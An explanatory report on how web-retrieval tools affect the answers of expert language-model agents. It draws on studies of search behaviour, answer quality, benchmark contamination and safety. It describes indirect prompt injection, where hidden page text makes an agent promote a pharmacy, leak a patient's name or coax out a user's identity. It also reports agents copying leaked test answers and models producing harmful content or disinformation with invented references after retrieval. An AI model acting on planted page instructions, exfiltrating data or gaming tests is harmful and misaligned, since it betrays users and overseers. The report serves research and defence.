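# Web-retrieval tools for expert language-model agents: effects on the security and quality of their answers

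## How a fetched page becomes part of an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing that ends at some date, and without outside help it can draw only on that training. A retrieval tool is a function that the model can call to search the web or fetch the page at a given address. An expert agent is a language model that can call such tools and that a developer has set up to answer specialist questions in medicine, law, security, finance or science. Retrieval lets the agent use recent information, such as a court ruling from last week or a drug label from last month. But anyone can publish a web page, and whoever wrote the page that the agent fetches has some influence over the answer.

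Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and her doctor has just prescribed an antifungal drug that came onto the market this spring. A pharmacist asks such an agent whether she can take both, and at what dose.

### From question to answer

The model produces text and cannot reach the web by itself. If the developer has offered it a search function, it can write a call containing the function's name and the search terms. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to what the model reads next. Whether the model searches depends on the model itself and on the developer's instructions, and assistants differ widely in how often they do.

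The agent's search query is much shorter than the user's question. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee et al., 2026) studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from four commercial assistants. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The pharmacist's paragraph might become the two drug names plus "interaction dose adjustment". Most of the terms in a first query come from the conversation, so the agent can send the search engine a detail about the patient from an earlier message. Later queries take more and more of their terms from earlier results, so whoever wrote the first page can influence what the agent searches for next.

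The search engine returns a ranked list of addresses, and the lists are short by the standards of ordinary web search. The averages from the donated conversations vary a good deal:

| Assistant | Queries per question | Addresses per query | Addresses per question | Share of addresses cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 | 14.06 | 43.24 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.80 | 9.19 | 16.61 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.55 | 8.95 | 40.68 | 1.8% |
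| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 5.46 | 14.37 | 34.1% |

The engines also tend to return different sites. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok, while Claude's search returned neither. Our pharmacist could therefore ask two assistants the same question and get answers based on quite different sites.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the developer documentation for the function that Claude models use, describes how a deployed product handles the next step, fetching the page. The tool retrieves the full text at an address, extracts the text from PF files, and returns a web page as plain text with its title and the time of retrieval. It does not support pages that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript. It cuts off text beyond a limit that the developer can set, and it may return a stored copy instead of the current page. When a pharmacist asks about a drug, the cut may remove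 interactions listed near the end of a long label, and a stored copy may predate a correction. Conversion to plain text also discards the page's appearance, so text hidden from human visitors can reach the model looking like any other sentence. How often models follow instructions hidden in a page also depends on whether it arrives as plain text, HTML or a snapshot of the rendered page.

The software then inserts the text into the context, which is everything the model reads before it writes. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper about 125,000, while the pharmacist's question is a few dozen. Strangers may therefore have written nearly all of the text the model reads.

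Finally, the model writes the answer, with citations. Anthropic's tool can tie a claim to an exact range of characters in the fetched text, which makes the claim easy to check. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used other models to judge whether a source supported each one. Those models agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. The citation beside the claim supported 30 to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. At least 15 to 20% had no support in any retrieved page. These ungrounded claims were the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them. So the sentence about the warfarin dose may come from the label, from a forum post that the answer doesn't mention, or from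 the model's training.

### One sequence, no hard boundary

When the model starts to write, its context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the pharmacist's question and the fetched page, all in one sequence of tokens with no separate channel for commands. The model computes a likely next token from that sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats.

Language models lack the separation between commands and data that can protect databases from SQL injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. But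 if a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's language model to approve the candidate, the line reaches the model in the same way as the recruiter's request.

Developers use special tokens to mark where the user's turn and a tool result begin, and they train the model to treat these parts differently. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out two weaknesses in this labeling. A token's position shows where it is in the sequence, but not who wrote it. The markers also belong to the same vocabulary as the rest of the text, so a page can contain a copy of the marker that opens the user's turn.

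Stripping copied role markers out of every fetched page would give only limited protection, because the model also relies on other cues. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model has assigned to a passage, such as user, tool result or its own reasoning. They trained the classifiers on identical web text inside different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then tested a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. The classifiers gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labelled everything as the user's words. In this conversation, the style of the text determined the role the model assigned, and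 the markers had almost no effect. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

Models do not obey every page they read. Ye and colleagues also hid a plain order to upload a secret file in a page that an agent had to summarise, and all but one of their models complied in only 0 to 2% of attempts (the exception complied in 26%). But *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the narrow theoretical claim that training alone cannot guarantee that a model separates instructions from data so long as nothing outside the model records the origin of each piece of text in a form that an attacker cannot forge. A different architecture might provide that guarantee. One existing design, ASIDE, gives instructions and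 data distinct internal representations from the first layer onward, which a page's author cannot change. For ordinary models, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a security boundary. David C concludes that developers should assume some attacks will succeed and use ordinary code to limit what the agent can then do.

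### Five ways a page can change the outcome

In the pharmacist's case they would look like this:

- The page supplies facts. The official label is newer than the model's training, and it gives the dose reduction for patients on warfarin.
- The page supplies falsehoods. A seller's site claims that the new drug has no known interactions, and the agent repeats the claim.
- The page gives orders. An invisible line tells any AI model to recommend a particular online pharmacy, and the recommendation turns up in the answer.
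- The page weakens a refusal. Another user asks how to poison someone with the drug, and the model, which would have refused, answers after reading a page about the dangers of overdose.
- The page causes data to be sent out. A hidden line tells the agent to fetch an address with the patient's name in it, and the owner of that address finds the name in the server's records.

The invisible recommendation is an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction placed in content the model will read to make it follow the content's author instead of the user. The leak of the patient's name usually starts with one too, but the seller's false claim needs no instruction. Both the seller's site and the page with the hidden line are planted pages if somebody wrote or altered them to change what models say or do. The overdose page need not be planted. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and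 Gurusamy, 2026) found that models' refusals weakened after they read authentic, unaltered pages, including pages that argued against the harmful act. A filter that looks for commands would not flag such a page.

Preventing leaks requires a different precaution, because the outgoing request itself can disclose sensitive data. Anthropic lets Claude fetch only addresses that the user supplied or that appeared in earlier results, so the model can't fetch a new address it has written to include a patient's name. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool with both untrusted text and sensitive data.

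### Measuring the effects

Most of the standard measures come from test beds such as AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with 629 attack cases. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines utility without attack as the share of tasks the agent solves when nobody interferes. Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

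The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully instead of refusing. It can be high even when there is no attacker. Nawal and colleagues grade harm from 1 to 5 and report a mean score instead of a rate. A false positive is a legitimate page or passage that a filter blocks or removes.

Imagine that a hospital tests its agent before and after it installs a filter against hidden instructions. The numbers are invented.

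| Measure | Test material | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility without attack | 100 ordinary questions | 90% | 78% |
| Utility under attack | the same 100, each with one planted page | 80% | 76% |
| Attack success rate | the same 100 attacked questions | 12% | 2% |
| Harmful-answer rate | 50 requests that call for a refusal | 10% | 10% |
| False positives | 400 honest pages | none | 40 pages, or 10% |

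The filter stops five attacks in six. But if the agent retrieves a planted page for only one question in a thousand, then over 10,000 questions the filter prevents one successful attack and loses the hospital about 1,200 correct answers. The filter could still be the right choice if that attack would have exposed every patient's record, but the hospital can't decide this from the attack success rate alone.

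Real filters can reduce utility more than this invented one. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, tests the filter PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of a fixed attack text from under 10% to zero, but utility without attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The benchmark's own attacks got past the filter in 8.2% of cases, a higher success rate than the fixed text achieved without the filter. A low success rate for a fixed list of texts is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop adaptive attacks, which attackers adjust to the defence.

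An attacker is also more likely to succeed with several attempts. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as lost if any one of several attacks succeeds. If five different texts each independently worked 12% of the time, at least one would work in 47% of cases.

### History

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it search Bing, follow links, scroll, find phrases and quote passages. When browsing ended, the model received the question and its saved quotations and used them to write an answer with citations. The team trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations and some 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The team warned that citations made the answers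 look more authoritative and could lead users to rely on them too much, and it found that the model quoted highly unreliable sources on some trick questions. Its discussion of live web access covered harm the model could do to the web, such as editing Wikipedia to create a convincing reference. The team thought that risk very low, since the browser could only send searches and follow existing links.

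*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how text in a web page can act as instructions to a model that reads it, and named this indirect prompt injection. The researchers built mock applications and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. In one test, hidden text told the chatbot to find out the user's real name without arousing suspicion. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the weather; the chatbot went on to ask about his work and whether he wrote under a pen name, and later offered him a link containing a code made from his name. Other hidden texts led to false summaries and a fake gift-card offer. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed text meant to override its rules, but it accepted such text from a page. The demonstrations were individual examples, and the researchers delivered the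 hidden text through local pages that Bing Chat read in the Edge browser's sidebar, so they did not have to get a planted page into the search results.

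## The same prompts answered with and without web search

Amani and colleagues studied what search adds to an answer by giving models the same prompts with and without the search tool. They used 1,000 opening messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had donated. They excluded messages containing personal information and sent the rest to four models, released between February and May 2026, through the companies' APIs. Each model decided whether to search. When it did, the researchers ran the prompt again with search switched off.

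Half of the 1,000 messages had led ChatGPT to search when users first sent them, and half had not. Searches are much rarer in ordinary use, occurring in only about 6% of exchanges in the donated ChatGPT data. The sample is therefore good for comparing answers with and without search, but not for estimating how much search improves the average conversation.

### How often the models searched

GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of the 1,000 prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the developer's instructions, Amani and colleagues used three OpenAI models whose system prompts other people had extracted and posted online. They copied each model's search instructions to the other two and sent the same 1,000 prompts again.

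The instructions had some effect on how often the models searched. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose own instructions are to search whenever it is even slightly unsure, searched the web on 634 prompts with those instructions and on 478 with the ones written for GPT-5.3-chat. But GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's. A developer who wants a medical agent to check the current drug label every time can't rely on an instruction alone to make a model that rarely searches do so.

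The extracted instructions for GPT-5.3-chat tell it to verify medical, legal and financial facts online when a mistake could do serious harm. But in the donated conversations, which span several years and many models, ChatGPT searched the web much less often for health questions than for travel questions.

### Scores with search on and off

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, graded every answer from 1 to 5 on three measures. Factuality measures whether the answer is correct and up to date, completeness whether it covers all parts of the request, and relevance whether it keeps to what the user wanted. In the three middle columns of the table, the first number is the average score with search off and the second is the average for the same prompts with search on. The last column covers the prompts for which search was on but the answering model did not use it.

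| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance | Unsearched prompts (factuality / completeness / relevance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 | 3.26 → 4.06 | 3.97 / 4.08 / 4.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.72 | 4.36 / 4.21 / 4.45 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 | 4.18 → 4.24 | 4.42 / 4.45 / 4.61 |
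| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 | 3.48 → 3.74 | 3.85 / 4.07 / 4.26 |

Search improved the answers of GPT and DeepSeek on every measure. Grok's answers became more factual and more complete, but their small rise in relevance could be chance (p = 0.147). Claude's answers covered more of what users had asked but became slightly less factual and slightly less relevant, and both declines were larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.0038 and 0.0015).

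The last column shows that every model scored higher on the prompts it answered without searching, but this doesn't mean that search does harm, because the prompts were different. With search off, GPT scored 2.81 for factuality on the prompts it had chosen to search for and 3.97 on the others. It had no web access in either case, so the difference must come from the prompts. The models tend to skip the search when they can already answer, as with the programming, maths and language questions that seldom led to a search in the donated conversations. When GPT did search, it closed more than half of the gap between the two groups of prompts. The researchers never forced a search, so nobody knows whether one would also have improved the other answers.

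The same selection makes it hard to compare the models. GPT's gain of 0.69 is an average over 140 prompts on which it did badly without search. Claude's loss is an average over 825 prompts, many of which it could probably have answered well without search. When the scores are weighted by the number of prompts to give an average for all 1,000, search raised factuality from 3.81 to 3.90 for GPT, from 3.56 to 3.95 for Grok and from 3.06 to 3.43 for DeepSeek, and lowered it from 3.58 to 3.48 for Claude.

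Grok's overall factuality was thus only marginally higher than GPT's, although Grok used search on more than five times as many prompts. Grok's searches returned 17,090 addresses and GPT's 4,940, so if every result is a chance for a stranger to influence the answer, Grok had about three and a half times as many such chances.

### How reliable is the judge?

These scores all depend on one automated judge, which received the user's question and the model's answer but no reference answer. To check the judge, three of the paper's authors rated 30 answers. Its score was within one point of their median in 67% of cases for factuality, 73% for completeness and 77% for relevance.

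Coming within one point of the median is a loose test on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every answer a 4 would pass whenever the median was 3, 4 or 5. The human raters were within a point of each other more often, in 83 to 87% of comparisons, but their agreement was much weaker when measured by weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.332 for completeness, 0.223 for relevance and 0.005 for factuality. Amani and colleagues point out that kappa can be low when one rater is consistently stricter than another. Even so, a value that close to zero means the raters had hardly any shared view of factuality for the judge to match.

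Random mistakes by the judge should mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but a consistent bias would not. The judge might favour answers that cite sources, which would raise the scores for search, or it might mark down correct facts newer than its training data, which would lower them. The p-values don't account for such bias, because they reflect only how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt. The factuality gains of more than 0.6 points for GPT and DeepSeek are probably too large for bias alone to explain. Claude's loss of 0.12 points may not be, so the safest conclusion is that search had little effect on Claude's factuality.

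### Reading the page or only the snippet

Tasks with known answers avoid much of this difficulty. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of search-using models and gave them all the same stored search results. Search raised their accuracy at checking factual claims by 27 to 42 percentage points, a much clearer benefit than in the replayed conversations.

But the models often didn't read the pages they had found. A search engine returns a short extract, or snippet, with each link, and the models answered from snippets alone in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases, depending on the configuration. These answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. They also had unfaithful citations more often, in 6.4% of cases compared with 2.3%.

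These rates pool all seven configurations, so part of the difference may come from weaker models opening fewer pages. Still, an expert agent that reads only the search snippet for a drug label might see last year's dose and miss the correction on the page.

### Where the claims come from

Retrieved pages that were used in an answer but not cited were nearly as good a source of facts as the cited ones. In ChatGPT's answers to the donated conversations, claims supported only by uncited pages scored 3.33 for factuality, against 3.35 for claims supported by a citation elsewhere in the answer. However, a pharmacist who wants to check a claim supported only by uncited pages has no link to follow.

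In the replayed prompts, as in the donated conversations, claims without any support scored lowest:

| Model | Supported by the citation beside the claim | Supported only by an uncited search result | No support found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.47 | 2.88 | 2.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.41 | 3.11 | 2.86 |

Claude's claims scored only 3.00 even when the adjacent citation supported them. Grounding measures whether a claim agrees with its source, and the source may be wrong or outdated.

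The low scores for unsupported claims have more than one possible explanation. Amani and colleagues suspect that the models took these claims from their training. They may be right, but a claim could also lack support because it concerns an obscure topic that the web covers badly and that models would tend to get wrong anyway. A supported claim would also look unsupported if the researchers' software failed to open the page that supports it. Support can also be hard to judge, and human raters agreed on it only 78% of the time in a check of 30 examples.

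Ten sites supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's search results in the donated conversations and 32.3% of Grok's. The models tended to cite the more popular sites among their results. Amani and colleagues measured popularity with the Tranco ranking of websites, and they call the higher-ranked sites more authoritative. On specialist questions, however, a more popular site can be less authoritative, since Reddit, for example, is far more popular than any pharmacology journal.

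Invented links were rare. The researchers counted a link as invented if the page did not exist and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine held no copy. By this count, about 2% of the links that ChatGPT cited from its search results were invented, and the share was lower on the other three platforms. A reader who clicks on a citation will therefore usually find a real page, but that page may not support the claim.

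### Questions from cancer patients

The replayed prompts covered everything that people ask a chatbot. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested one medical specialty, using 282 questions that patients and relatives had sent to the helpline of the Pancreatic Cancer Action Network, an American charity. Oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) wrote a marking scheme for each question. For a question about high doses of vitamin C during chemotherapy, an answer earned 10 points for noting that the leading American treatment guidelines do not recommend it, 10 for advising the patient to consult an oncologist first, and 5 for identifiable citations to every study it mentioned.

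Web search did not improve either model's score on the 40 questions used for the comparison. The marking schemes for these questions called for references, so one would expect search to help. GPT-5 scored 73.8% without search and 72.8% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8% without it and 63.9% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.65 and 0.25). With only 40 questions, the test could easily have missed a real difference of a few points in either direction, and both models date from 2025.

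The grading was more reliable than in the replayed conversations. GPT-5 marked the answers and agreed with the doctors (a kappa of 0.53) about as well as the doctors agreed with each other (0.52). This is probably because of the marking schemes, since deciding whether an answer mentions a particular fact is easier than rating its factuality from 1 to 5.

Zhao and colleagues looked for why search hadn't helped. The models searched in more than 80% of cases but often used poor sources. Where the marking scheme required a reference, GPT-5 supplied an appropriate one 83.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 52.5%. Claude and Gemini frequently cited general web pages where the doctors wanted peer-reviewed research. Yet 95.8% of Claude's links supported its claims, the best result of the three. An audit that checked only whether links supported claims would have ranked Claude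 first and missed the weakness of its sources. These sources were too general for the purpose, which is a separate problem from deliberately false pages.

Search also led models to omit things they already knew. When asked about clinical trials, one model explained the trial phases with search off but left them out with search on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that retrieved material can crowd out a model's own knowledge. This can't be a general rule, since all four models in the replayed conversations gave more complete answers with search. But their answers were less complete to begin with, and a model that already covers most of what a specialist would say has more knowledge that search could displace.

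Exam questions give a more favourable result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent from Alibaba that searches and reads in repeated rounds. Some of the authors work at the laboratory that built it. They gave it six sets of medical questions, with search off and on:

| Question set | Search off | Search on |
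|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets (exam practice questions) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian postgraduate entrance exams) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA (licensing and specialist board exams) | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 medical questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% |

The agent gained about 2 to 3 points on the first three sets and 9 to 15 points on the others. Search could add little where the model already scored around 90%. Multiple-choice questions also suit retrieval better than helpline questions do, because a single fact can settle the answer and the agent loses nothing by leaving out the rest. Unfortunately, the answers to many exam questions are also on the web.

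### Citations in court

Legal research has no comparison as direct as these. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the small literature on legal AI, found that the studies measure different things, from errors in commercial research tools to law professors' preferences between human and machine answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a preregistered evaluation in which commercial research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17 to 33% of queries, and compares this with another study's figure of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The two studies tested different systems, so the difference between the figures suggests that retrieval helps lawyers but doesn't measure its effect.

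*Commit or Abstain?* also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

A second agent could check the citations before a lawyer files them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this on 1,300 legal brief excerpts with inserted errors modelled on mistakes in real filings. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about 41% of its warnings were right, so a lawyer who followed them up would check more good citations than bad ones. The agent also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that AI systems and litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. An agent that searches only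 the open web may fail to find a genuine case.

### When the answers to the test are online

Tests such as the medical exams can overstate the benefit of search, because an agent may find the question published online with its answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination and tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 difficult questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

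Access to the official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA is restricted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. Some had removed the marker string that is supposed to help developers keep the questions out of training data. The agents retrieved copies of the test for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2 to 4% in GPQA. In one case, the agent calculated its own answer, noticed that the dataset gave a different one, and submitted the dataset's answer.

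The agents did better on the questions affected by the leak in two of the three tests, but those questions may just have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is enough to change the order of two closely matched models, but it explains very little of the benefit of search. The score of Perplexity's strongest agent, Sonar Deep Research, roughly tripled on that test with search turned on.

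Hugging Face is only one site, however. In another run, the researchers restricted the search to pages older than the test, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell again compared with unrestricted search. Newer pages must have helped the agents. Some of them may have contained leaked answers, and others may have been legitimate sources. Contamination also depends on the search engine. The agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face.

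Wang and colleagues checked whether the agent retrieved leaked answers to questions in their six medical sets from anywhere on the web. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, read what the agent retrieved and judged whether it gave away the answer. MedMCQA had the worst leakage, with answers exposed for 507 of 2,089 questions. The agent's working guess was right 19% of the time before it saw an exposed answer and 79% of the time one step later.

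Based on the reported counts, excluding the 507 questions would lower the agent's accuracy with search from 87.3% to about 85%, still well above the 72.5% it reached on the full set without search. So the leaks account for only a modest part of the gain, unless the detector missed many of them. On a smaller set where humans checked its work, the detector found 83.3% of the leaks.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure matches a gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on those whose search results included no address associated with test material. But the agent saw the answer for only three of the 149 questions, and leaving those out lowers its score by about 1.5 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between the questions.

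Leaks can be common without inflating a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it already scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and it scored 99% with search.

It is also not always clear what should count as a leak. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) ran web searches for 513 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions, but only 13.8% of the questions also had a substantial part of their own wording there. The other answers may have come from ordinary reference pages, which retrieval tools are meant to find. Valyu Deep Research, an agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leak rate on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA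 questions are based on PubMed articles, which a doctor asking the same questions would want the agent to find.

Blocking a few known sites does not protect future tests well enough. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters, checking the agents' search logs for the wording of test questions, and fully disclosing both. Wang and colleagues would go further and give every agent the same closed collection of documents. That allows a fair comparison, but it excludes the open web, including its outdated labels and sellers' pages.

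The replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, since they began as private messages and nobody had published an answer key. The helpline questions had the same advantage until Zhao and colleagues released the marking schemes, which are now on Hugging Face.

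## Harmful answers after reading honest pages

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things such as fraud, malware and weapons. Most of this training involves no retrieved documents, which may be why even an honest page can weaken refusals.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered once on its own and once with five paragraphs that a keyword search had found in English Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions on its own and to 9.2% with the paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs included a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time with the other sets, so dangerous information in Wikipedia does not explain most of the increase. Safe paragraphs also raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude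 3.5 Sonnet, the most robust of the eleven, went only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

An and colleagues then read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe paragraphs. Some put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one model took a text on why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and used it to write a misleading speech denying climate change. Other answers contained details that the paragraphs lacked, so the model must have drawn on its training despite instructions to use only the documents. Low scores could also be misleading. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but it looked safe because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it had just received.

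Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, let agents search Wikipedia or the open web themselves. All five models refused harmful requests less often with either kind of search. On one set of requests, Llama 3.2 refused 82% of the time without retrieval, 65% with Wikipedia and about 62% with the web. The team also tried a prompt that told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The results were mixed, although the team concludes that such prompts fail. With the prompt, Llama's two web agents refused 79% and 82% of the time, about as often as the model without retrieval, while the refusal rate of one of Mistral's web agents fell from 57% to 55%.

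Yu and colleagues also conclude that the loss of refusals depends little on what the agent retrieves. They varied the source and depth of the search. But an agent that searches for a harmful subject will mostly find pages about that subject, whichever source it uses, so these tests can't show whether the pages' subject affects refusals. Testing that would require researchers to choose the pages themselves.

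### One page, delivered in different ways

Nawal and colleagues took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The requests cover cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, misinformation, harassment, other illegal or harmful acts, and copyright violation. For each request, an automated search collected real web pages, and GPT-4 scored each page from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the request and from 1 to 5 on its stance. A stance score of 1 meant that the page opposes the act or warns against it, and a 5 meant that it supplies what the request asks for. The researchers kept at most one relevant page per stance level for each request, for a total of 1,405 pages. They stored copies so that every model read the same text.

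Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then received each request in four ways. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | What the model received | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The request alone | 1.80 |
| Pasted page | The text of the page, followed by the request | 2.47 |
| Fetched page | An address and the request in one message; the model fetched the page and answered | 2.66 |
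| Page fetched earlier | The address in one message, the request in the next | 2.44 |

If a score of 3 or more counts as harmful, the harmful-answer rate rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% with a fetched page. All eight models became more harmful.

These averages probably understate the effect on dangerous requests. A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, which the models often reproduced from memory, so adding a page raised the score only from 3.14 to 3.30. Without the copyright requests, the mean would rise from roughly 1.4 with no page to 2.5 with one. Cybercrime requests showed the largest increase, at 1.50 points.

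The scoring seems more reliable than it was for the replayed conversations, presumably because recognising a refusal is easier than judging whether a medical claim is true. On 400 answers, GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.74) nearly as well as two annotators agreed with each other (0.79). In 92.1% of about 800 cases, a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o on whether an answer was harmful. The results for Llama-3.1-8B need more caution, because in 47% of cases it responded to the fetched page with another tool call instead of an answer, and GPT-4o scored those calls too.

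### Fetching and answering in the same turn

The fetched page led to more harmful answers than the pasted page, although both contained the same text. The mean score was 0.22 points lower when the model fetched the page in response to an innocent message and saw the harmful request only afterwards. Seven of the eight models showed this difference. Nawal and colleagues call the effect commitment bias, meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request after it has already acted on it by fetching the page.

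An extra turn might also help simply by giving the model another chance to refuse. The researchers checked this in further tests on six models, using the pages that came closest to supplying what the request asked for. Fetching the page a turn earlier lowered the score by 0.29 points. Adding a greeting before the usual combined message lowered it by only 0.10, so the extra turn explains at most about a third of the benefit.

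Putting one trivia question between the fetch and the harmful request lowered the score by a further 0.11 points, and a second question lowered it by only 0.02 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving the fetch out of the turn that contained the request, rather than from placing the page further back in the conversation. Another test put the page in the prompt, labelled as a tool result, but without a real tool call. Eight of the nine models still scored higher with a real fetch, although one of those differences could easily be chance.

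These tests show that timing matters, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Some evidence from image tools, which don't retrieve web pages, suggests that using a tool can weaken refusals by itself. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested models that work with images and can call tools for zooming and tagging. On three safety benchmarks, the leading models they tested refused less reliably when using tools, and failures to refuse rose by up to 68.7% in relative terms.

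Fetching the page first takes developers little effort. It also improved accuracy on 94 harmless trivia questions, from an average of 68.5% to 85.0% across seven models, perhaps because the model no longer had to manage the tool and answer the question at once. But people usually paste a link and ask their question in the same message, so the software around the model would have to split the message. Fetching first also removed only about a quarter of the total increase in harmfulness. Mean harmfulness was still 2.44, well above the 1.80 with no page, so most of the increase must come from the page itself.

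### Pages that warn against the act

Fetching a page that opposed the harmful act raised the mean score to 2.25, from 1.80 with no page, although such a page might be expected to encourage refusal. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. The mean was 2.91 for pages that supplied what the request asked for, and 2.71 to 2.73 for the three stance levels in between.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for disinformation about a war. It refused when it had no web page to read. After reading a fact-checker's article debunking the claim, it wrote the disinformation and added references that the article didn't contain.

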